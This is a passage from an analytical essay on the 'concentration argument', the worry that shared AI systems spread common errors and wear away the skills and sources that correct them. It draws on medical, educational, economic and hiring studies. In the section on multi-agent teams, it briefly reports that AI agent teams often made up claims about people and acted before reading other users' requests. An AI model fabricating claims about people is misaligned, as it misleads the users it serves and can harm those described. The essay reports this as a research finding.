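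Disagreement can be useful even before anyone runs a test. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, borrows the philosopher José Medina's term "epistemic friction" for the way other perspectives challenge a prevailing view and expose its gaps. Ramsoomair argues that language models reduce this friction by smoothing over differences in how people write and think, and that underrepresented groups lose the most. In the outbreak, an investigator who suspects the water supply would make the others explain why they blame the chicken, and they might then notice that two of the patients are vegetarians.

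People can sometimes recover from a short list that doesn't contain the right answer. If the laboratory finds nothing wrong with the one restaurant on the list, the investigators know they have to keep looking. Scientists often get no such warning. Hao and colleagues worry that a field could settle on explanations that work fairly well and stop looking for better ones. Its experiments would keep succeeding, so nothing would prompt anyone to look for a hypothesis that everyone had missed.

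## Do independent skills and sources wear away?

Biologists accepted the wrong number of human chromosomes for three decades, until two researchers with a better technique corrected the error. The fourth premise of the concentration argument is that such corrections are becoming harder, because people lose skills they no longer practice and independent sources lose readers and contributors. The strong conclusion depends on this premise more than on any other. Even if most people use and believe a few systems that make the same errors, those errors won't last if someone who doesn't rely on the systems can expose them and be heard.

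Noticing a fault may not take many people. Suppose each independent specialist has a 1 percent chance of noticing a particular fault in a given year. With 1,000 specialists, the chance that at least one notices it is above 99 percent, and it would stay above 99 percent if half of them were lost. With 100 specialists, the chance is 63 percent, and losing half would lower it to 39 percent. A decline in average skill is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many capable people are left. Nothing regularly shows whether people could still catch a wrong answer, in the way that outages show whether they have another chatbot to use.

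### Doctors who use AI on some days

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it in the three months afterward. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

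The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. The rate fell most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, which could happen by chance after an unusually good three months.

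Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. They may have become careless enough to cancel out its help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent during and 36.3 percent after. But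 the three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last period, and nearly all of the lasting gain disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, since the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because they tested doctors after taking the tool away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors were paying less attention, since three months is a short time to forget a skill built up over decades. But someone has to notice a tool's faults while it is still in use, so the Polish setting is more relevant to the fourth premise.

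A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered one center and that the tool's developers took part. But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without AI as with it. This could mean that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the evidence for deskilling as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, and that seems right.

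### Students who have yet to learn

Experienced doctors eventually retire, so correction also depends on whether younger people acquire the skills. Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 found different effects. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers were supposed to use Google's tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy with an AI tutor, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without one. Students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

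The way students use AI may explain some of the difference. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes separate trials in which 61 percent of the people with access to AI mainly asked it for solutions, and later did worse on their own than they had at the start. Another 27 percent mainly asked for hints and explanations, and they improved. The two groups began at the same level, and Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the kind of use caused the difference in results. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. In Sierra Leone the teachers organized the lessons, so less depended on the students' own inclinations.

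### Fewer questions, readers and clicks

Skilled people can correct others only if others can see their work. For programmers, the place for this used to be Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website. It received about 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, about 108,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 25,000 in December 2024. By the end of 2025, it was down to a few thousand a month.

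The site had therefore lost nearly half its questions before ChatGPT existed. To isolate the effect of AI, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar sites, including some in countries where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, report that this study found a drop of about a quarter in six months relative to the comparison sites. They add that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge still exists. But when a programmer discovers in a private chat that a model's answer is wrong, the chat doesn't alert anyone else to the error.

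Wikipedia has declined much less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, said in October 2025 that human page views were down about 8 percent from a year earlier, and blamed AI answers and social media. The English edition had already lost about a third of its active editors between 2007 and 2013. AI does seem to have its own effect, since Lyu and colleagues found that reading and writing fell more on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. People can still use an article with fewer readers to catch a chatbot's error, but there are fewer people who might notice and fix mistakes in the article itself.

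News organizations depend on readers for money as well as for corrections. When Pew Research Center tracked 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15 percent of those that didn't. This may be partly because Google shows summaries for questions that are easy to answer. American newspapers had already cut newsroom jobs from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, so AI can't have caused most of the loss of reporters. The remaining reporters can still correct AI systems, as fact-checkers did with the false accusation against James Talarico. These corrections help even voters who never visit a news site, but fact-checkers need funding to make them.

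### When common knowledge is cheaper

Two formal models explore where these trends might lead. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, represents everything there is to know as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 simulated people can learn nothing, pay full price to draw from the whole curve, as a historian does in an archive, or pay less for an AI answer that comes only from the middle. The most recent 100 draws make up public knowledge. People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Over time, they learn which kind of draw earns them more.

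Public knowledge stays close to the full distribution when AI answers cost the same as the alternative. A 20 percent discount on AI answers leaves it 2.3 times as far from the truth, because too few people pay to sample the tails.

This result depends on how much the AI leaves out. In the standard version, the AI provides only knowledge within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes over 40 percent of knowledge. If it excludes only knowledge beyond two standard deviations, the harm is minimal. The model also assumes that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and mistakes existing public knowledge for the whole curve, so the range the AI provides shrinks each time. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but the loss doesn't keep growing. People also prevent much of the damage if they learn the value of rare knowledge faster. Real AI models favor common answers, but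 Schaeffer and colleagues got somewhat more variety just by changing the instructions, so a fixed cutoff is probably too pessimistic.

AI models can narrow in a similar way when developers train them on other models' output. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output, and found that rare material disappeared first. A rare fact can drop out of one model's output by chance, just as a small group can be missing from a sample of people, and a model trained only on that output can't bring it back. Keeping human writing in the training data can prevent this. Text rephrased by a model can make training more efficient, and models can learn something new from output that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. The problem is harder when chatbots search the web and find their own writing. *RAG Collapse* (2026) shows that their answers then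 narrow even without retraining. A person may also write an article around a chatbot's list of the best films, and software that detects AI writing won't flag it.

### Advice that makes learning seem pointless

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider a danger that arises even when AI gives excellent advice. A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis also learns a little about the disease in general, and this knowledge eventually reaches other doctors. If an AI makes the diagnosis, she has less reason to make the effort, and other doctors lose what she would have learned.

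In the model, *X* is the community's stock of general knowledge. Each person sees the stock and chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into learning. The effort tells them about their own case, and so does the AI. It also adds to the common stock, while changes in the world make part of the stock out of date. The next period's stock is given by

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *k* × *e*) + *s*

where *k* is larger if people share more of what they learn, and *s* is larger if the world changes faster.

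The central assumption is that knowing about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. A smaller stock of general knowledge therefore makes effort to learn less rewarding, so people make less of it and the stock shrinks further. Better AI advice starts this spiral by reducing what people gain from their own effort.

Whether the spiral ends at zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. When the stock *X* is close to zero, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to *X*², but people supply effort proportional to *X*^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed as *X* shrinks, so a small stock dwindles to nothing. A large stock can survive until the AI's advice passes a certain accuracy, but beyond that point every stock collapses. If ε is below 4, the stock always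 settles at a positive level, which falls as the advice improves. In both cases, once advice is accurate enough, improving it further makes people worse off in the long run.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. Economists usually find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. Learning may be different, but nobody has measured the elasticity for learning with AI. Kallel and El Louadi rightly call the elasticity of effort the pivotal unknown, but they define it as the response to AI accuracy, and the threshold of 4 applies to a different elasticity.

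When the model's assumptions are relaxed, general knowledge usually declines instead of collapsing. If AI itself discovers some general knowledge, the stock can't fall to zero, although better advice still lowers it. By the same equation, a few people who study regardless of the reward would also keep it above zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and older people who keep teaching could have the same effect. Total collapse is also impossible if knowing about one's own case has some value by itself, because people then keep making some effort. And if AI's ability to spread general knowledge improves quickly enough as its advice improves, the stock may survive however good the advice becomes. The remaining stock could still be very small, though, and ten specialists are much less likely than a thousand to notice a fault.

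More sharing always helps in this model. But *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a related model and finds that replacing specialized local systems with a single global system worsens learning about at least one subject.

People may also return to learning for themselves when copying fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off on average. Copiers save effort, but fewer people then keep track of a changing world. The paradox held when people could copy an AI that learned from the population's average, but not when those who had copied a bad answer could then learn for themselves. This remedy works only when people can recognize the error.

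### Earlier tools and the skills they replaced

People have long worried about losing skills. Plato wrote of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi cite the long history of such alarms as one objection to the collapse model. Pocket calculators, for example, left many people unable to do long division quickly, but society still understood arithmetic. Some knowledge has been lost, such as the recipe for Roman concrete, but new tools seldom caused these losses.

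The US Navy is a closer comparison. Its academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites seemed to make it unnecessary. It started again in 2015 because officers feared that an enemy could jam or hack the signals. The Navy could recover the skill easily, since manuals still explained it and merchant officers had kept learning it under international rules. Medical schools and licensing bodies could protect doctors' skills in the same way, by requiring practice without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise expect minimum training standards to make effort less elastic.

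The earlier cases differ from AI in other ways too. A calculator is almost never wrong, whereas chatbots make mistakes, and often the same ones. Calculators also work just as well if nobody does arithmetic by hand, but chatbots depend on people who keep finding things out and writing them down. The Navy knew exactly which skill it had given up because it had dropped a course, whereas a hospital whose doctors use AI every day would have to test them without it to find out what they can still do.

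## The case for shared systems

Even if all four premises of the concentration argument were true, people might still be better off sharing a few AI systems. The people and sources that these systems replace also make mistakes, so a shared system that is wrong less often could leave a group with fewer false beliefs, even if nobody corrected the ones that remained. Researchers have worked out much of the theory for hiring, where firms can judge applicants for themselves or all use the same ranking.

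### Two firms and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that every firm can have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm even though all end up worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. A firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining applicant on its list.

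Suppose one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. Each firm's recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent, and the recruiters err independently. The algorithm does better, ranking the excellent applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

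| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the excellent applicant, compared with 44 percent if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 88 to 85 percent. If the shared algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter might have spotted her after the first passed her over.

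This happens only within a narrow range of accuracy. Suppose that when the algorithm doesn't rank the excellent applicant first, it is equally likely to rank her second or third. If it ranks her first less than two thirds of the time, one firm does better by keeping its recruiter. If it ranks her first more than 76 percent of the time, sharing the algorithm is better than using two recruiters. But unless the algorithm is perfect, the best arrangement is for one firm to use it and the other to use a recruiter. With the numbers in the table, that arrangement finds the excellent applicant 91 percent of the time.

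The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. In one case with two firms, the people hired are worth about 4 percent less than if both firms had used recruiters. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In some versions of the model, sharing makes no difference, and in others a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces, sharing can turn an overall gain into a loss. These losses can occur without the algorithm malfunctioning, so the firms might never notice them.

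### Who gets left out

Raghavan later co-wrote a defense of shared algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) compares monoculture with polyculture, in which firms use different algorithms. It begins with the best-known objection, that a person whom the shared algorithm underrates can't get a job anywhere. It cites the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for job after job and then learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of his mental health condition.

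Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten of them end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Firms that share one can't all hire its top-ranked applicant, so the applicant ranked second may be hired by another firm. If the firms use different algorithms, each may hire a different favorite, and somebody ranked second by all of them can be left out. This answers the claim that sharing excludes more people. It doesn't help Behm, whom a different algorithm might have favored, but somebody else would then have gone without that job.

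Sharing one algorithm could still shut out a whole group, such as people of one race. If every algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, using one would be more dangerous than using several. But if no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could never exclude an entire group, while several different ones could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither system is clearly safer, and add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one ranking decides everything.

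### Can one system be as wise as a crowd?

A stronger objection is that a shared system loses the benefit of differing errors, which the jury theorems depend on. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found a similar benefit in a model of a job market. As the number of firms with independent and equally accurate algorithms grows, the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 100 percent, as long as very large errors are rare enough.

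Hedden and Raghavan first point out that people's errors aren't independent either. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. A group of people deciding separately is therefore less accurate than the theorems suggest. How much less is an open question, and Ballestero and colleagues found that even two different AI models chose the same answer more often than two people did.

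They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can find and hire good applicants whom everyone else has overlooked. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculated how much value can be lost when firms choose their own sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon.) The best possible total value of the people hired is at most twice the total when no firm can gain by switching to another source.

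To see why, suppose the firms have settled on their sources, so that none would gain by switching, and consider the people they would have hired under the best arrangement. If people worth at least half of the best total have already been hired by the time the firms that would have chosen them get their turn, the actual total is at least half of the best. Otherwise, people worth at least half of it are still available. Each firm could switch to the source it would use under the best arrangement, and on average it would do at least as well as if it hired the person it would have chosen under that arrangement whenever that person was available. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least half of the best total.

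Most firms would be dismayed to lose half the value of their hires, though Hedden and Raghavan call this possible loss modest. Half is an upper limit, and the example that reaches it is contrived. The proof also assumes that nobody has negative value to a firm, and that advice is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If the right order could be only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit would rise from a factor of two to a factor of five. With no assumption about ordering, the factor can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

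Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, a single system that combines the outputs of several different ones. They simulated markets with 1,000 applicants in which each firm's estimate of an applicant contained a random error, typically half as large as the differences between applicants. In ordinary monoculture, all the firms shared one such estimate. In polyculture, each firm had its own. In the ensemble, all the firms shared the average of the polyculture's estimates. The ensemble led to the best hires, followed closely by polyculture, with ordinary monoculture somewhat further behind. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the firms' estimates, whereas each decision in polyculture used only one.

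This is a good argument that sharing a system need not lose information. But the benefit of averaging depends on the errors being independent, as they were in the simulation. With ten firms, averaging reduces a typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16. If half of the variance in the errors came from a source the firms shared, the typical error would fall only to about 0.37, and adding more firms could not reduce it below 0.35. The correlated errors that Hedden and Raghavan cite against polyculture therefore make their ensemble less useful too, though it would still match polyculture. Combining models also won't help with small groups that are missing from the models' shared data, as in Cohen and colleagues' example.

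An ensemble also needs somebody to keep making the separate judgments. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Combining several AI models would be much cheaper, but the models often make similar errors. And whoever operates the ensemble could still tamper with the combined answer, however varied the separate judgments were.

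### A shared system may stop looking

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system explores too little. Suppose an app recommends one of two bicycle repair shops, whichever has pleased a larger share of its customers so far. Shop A pleases 70 percent of customers in the long run and shop B pleases 60 percent. By bad luck, A pleases only one of its first three customers, while B pleases two. The app then keeps sending customers to B. B's score settles at around 60 percent, and A's stays at 33 percent because nobody goes there anymore. Zollman's doctors, who dropped the better treatment after unlucky early results, had the same problem.

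Now suppose the town has several apps that all start with the same few early reviews, and each then learns only from its own users. If each app has a 20 percent chance of settling permanently on the worse shop, three apps will all do so less than 1 percent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, someone who could see all the records would be more likely to identify the better option under polyculture.

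Each of the three apps still has a 20 percent chance of settling on the worse shop, so on average as many people go there as when everyone used one app. But the town now probably has the evidence to discover the mistake. People benefit only if someone compares the apps' records and the users of the wrong app hear about it.

Several things can make a shared system explore more. Google sometimes shows search results it expects to be worse to learn about them, and Netflix and LinkedIn experiment in similar ways. Some users ignore recommendations or have unusual tastes, and everyone else can learn from their experience. In hiring, firms have to explore a little because they can't all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 workers over 200 rounds of hiring. Polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture, but an ensemble got more value from its hires than either.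 The ensemble also identified the best workers about as well as polyculture.

### From hiring to belief

These results depend on features of hiring that beliefs mostly lack. There are only so many jobs, so an algorithm's mistake about one applicant leaves an opening for another. But a million people can hold the same false belief. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply to the exclusion objection works less well where nothing is scarce. For example, every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, and they would do so if they all used the same ranking.

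Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms lose out partly because only one of them can hire the excellent applicant, but true beliefs aren't scarce in this way. If a chatbot correctly tells one person when to plant tomatoes, everyone else can use the same answer. People who switch from their own judgment to a more accurate system are right more often, however many others do the same. The group loses only if it had been combining people's separate judgments into better answers than the system's, or if it needed somebody to notice the system's errors. On many everyday questions nobody was doing either, so sharing an accurate system is a clear gain.

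The argument from competition applies less well to finding false claims. A firm that discovers an overlooked applicant can hire that person, but someone who discovers a false claim often gains little. Suppose a chatbot's error costs each of a million users ten cents, and one of them could expose it with an hour's work. The correction would be worth $100,000 to the users collectively but only ten cents to the person who makes it. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar problem with exploration, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to gather information for future buyers.

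Some people profit from being right when others are wrong. An investor can bet against an overvalued company, a scientist can build a career on overturning an accepted result, and an AI company can advertise that its model avoids a rival's mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan mention drug companies, which have a reason to act differently on the same algorithm's advice because only one of them can patent a given compound. Competition probably protects these fields fairly well. It probably protects less well on questions such as what a local candidate said ten years ago, where finding the truth takes work and rarely pays.

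The factor-of-two limit also doesn't apply here. It holds only if nothing has negative value, but a false belief about the dose of a medicine can be much worse than no belief. It also requires advice to be right more often than wrong in every comparison, and this condition fails on exactly the questions where AI systems share a misconception.

### Doctors and AI with different errors

Some of the best evidence that combining human and AI judgment helps comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis. They had 40,762 answers from physicians, each listing one or more possible diagnoses. They asked five language models to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case, then combined the physicians' and models' lists by computer,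 giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than either alone. All five models combined outperformed 85 percent of the physicians, but adding a single physician still generally improved the result because physicians and models made different errors. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases. An individual physician named it in about a third of those cases, and a group of five named it in more than half. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

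The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now far out of date. Adding people helped the best model least, so a physician would probably add less to a current one. The cases were also chosen partly for teaching, and Zöller and colleagues say the improvement is probably the most that clinics could expect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent judgments makes people and AI more accurate.

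In both studies, the benefit came from judgments that people had made without the AI's help. The physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study never saw the models' answers. If they had, they might have adopted the errors that they were able to correct. The results are therefore good evidence for adding a shared system to a group that already thinks for itself, but not for letting the system replace the group's judgment.

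A shared tool can make people's errors less alike. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared people who worked with and without AI. A score for how many errors they had in common fell from about 47 without AI to 26 with it. Majority votes also improved on individual accuracy by more when people had the AI's help. Part of the drop in shared errors may reflect fewer errors overall. But people without the tool may also all fall for the same misleading feature of an image, and if the AI corrects that mistake, the remaining errors are more scattered. The concentration argument predicts the opposite, but this effect depends on the AI being right where people tend to make the same mistake.

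### One program for a whole screening service

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested a shared tool on a much larger scale in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the Swedish screening program, two radiologists normally read each breast scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

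The study mainly measured how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which often means that the screening missed something. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, and that improvement was statistically significant. The share was 73.8 percent without AI and 6.7 percentage points higher with it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. False alarms were no more common with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

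For most women, the program replaced a second human reader with software that everyone shared, and did at least as well. This is strong evidence that a group doesn't always lose by giving up independent judgments. Two radiologists with similar training may miss the same tumors, and the second reading takes a lot of time.

The trial, though, measured only how the system performs when it works normally, not how it would perform with a shared fault. If an update made the software rate some type of tumor as low risk, only one reader would check those scans throughout the program. Updates don't necessarily fix old blind spots either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of software for reading breast scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1 percent. For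 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the figure was about 45 percent with both versions.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, which kept the human readers independent of the AI. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan for discussion even if neither of them had flagged it. This worked better than the usual method. Adding AI as a third reader saves less work than replacing a radiologist with it, but a fault in the software would leave both human readings intact.

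### One agent for everyone

Sharing an AI system can also help people who want different things from a limited supply. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served every user with a team of agents, one for each user. The agents had to share a computing budget, schedule urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, fix and release software before a deadline, or place a group order or booking. Even when the separate agents could message each other, the single agent generally got better results for the group.

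With Claude Opus 5, for example, a single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result with the computing budget, while the team achieved 30 percent. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message with another user's request. More than half of the Claude teams' attempts at these orders included a made-up claim about someone.

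These tasks test coordination more than belief. The clinic task comes closest to collective reasoning, because in half of the scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, which different agents might take. The single agent heard every call and got 85 percent of these patients in on time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked, while the team did so for 70 percent. Missing information explains only part of this gap. In 80 percent of the team's failures, at least one agent eventually had all the facts, but the patient still didn't get an appointment.

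With better instructions, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose to 95 percent, above the single agent's original 84 percent. The single agent might also have improved with similar instructions, but the result suggests that much of the advantage of one shared agent comes from clear responsibility, which separate agents can have too.

Another experiment shows that using the same system isn't enough without coordination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. When all the agents learned that A had started working, they could all choose it, leaving B idle and completing six jobs instead of eight. If each had chosen A with a probability of 81 percent, they would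 have completed about 7.3 jobs on average. One agent in charge of all nine jobs could have sent six to A and two to B.

### Encyclopedias and search engines

People have relied on a few shared sources before, and most of them benefited. A family with an encyclopedia could look up thousands of things that none of them knew. The encyclopedia's mistakes reached every family that owned the same edition, but without it most of them would have had a worse answer or none. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 science entries in both *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Wikipedia. They found 123 errors in *Britannica* and 162 in Wikipedia, or about three and four per entry. *Britannica* disputed the method, but both works were clearly useful despite their errors.

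Wikipedia also shows how a shared source can make errors easier to correct. In May 2005, somebody added a false claim to the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, linking him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. It stayed there for about four months. Once his friends noticed it, anyone could see the claim and when it was added, and editors could remove it for every reader at once. A chatbot's developer can also correct an error centrally, but if a chatbot had made the claim only in a stranger's private conversation, Seigenthaler's friends could not have found it.

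Search engines are closer to chatbots in some ways. A handful of companies run them, Google handles most of the world's searches, and a change in its ranking affects what billions of people read. The results also differ somewhat between users. But a traditional results page lists several sources, so a reader can see when they disagree, even if many people only open the first. A chatbot usually merges its sources into one answer. The AI summaries that now appear above many search results do the same, so search engines are becoming more like chatbots.

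People who use an encyclopedia or a search engine still do most of the reasoning themselves. A student who looked up the causes of the First World War in *Britannica* had to decide which ones mattered most and write the essay. Thirty students with the same encyclopedia could therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts and notice each other's mistakes. If all thirty use a chatbot, it can give them the conclusion and the essay as well as the facts.

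## Ways to keep errors independent and visible

A teacher who doesn't want thirty copies of one chatbot's account of the First World War could have the students write down their own views before they use the chatbot. This remedy addresses premise 3 of the concentration argument, that people adopt the systems' errors. Other remedies are meant to make the systems' errors differ, or to preserve ways of catching errors without relying on the systems. Some help only during an outage and don't address errors that every system makes.

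### Thinking first

People who already have an answer can notice when the AI's differs. Whether this improves their work seems to depend on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents about chemical contamination in a fictional town and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. The documents varied in relevance, reliability and the side they took. The table shows average essay scores, which depended mainly on how many valid arguments people made.

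| When people could use the chatbot | 10 minutes in total | 30 minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of timing clearly differed between the two columns, but the gaps within the 30-minute column could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that thinking first hurts people in a hurry than that it helps people with more time. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late did write less one-sided essays than people who never got it, and they made about as many arguments.

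In a trial with 70 doctors, neither consulting an AI first nor answering first had a clear advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had some doctors consult a customized GPT-4 from the start of each written case, while others answered first and then revised. The first group scored 85 percent. The second scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent after. Doctors who started with the AI did about 9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI scored nearly 90 percent by itself, so the trial was a weak test of how well a first judgment protects doctors from a bad answer.

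Doctors who answered first also influenced the AI, because they pasted their answers into the chatbot. It was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering them, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when they were in the conversation and 3 percent when they weren't. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore write down their own answer and keep it out of the conversation.

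Software can also make people think first. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write about the four-day workweek. One group's chatbot offered only guidance until the writer had stated a position and a supporting claim, and then would also draft text. On average, this group copied 27 percent of their final essays from the AI, compared with 47 percent for people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start. The whole session took about as long for both groups.

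However, another group could unlock the drafting function after a similar delay whether or not they had written anything, and they copied just as little (25 percent). More than a third of this group finished before the function unlocked, but the result suggests that the delay and the guidance accounted for most of the reduction in copying. The essays were about equally varied in every group, including one that had no AI, so there was no lost variety to restore. Essays that the model wrote alone were much more alike.

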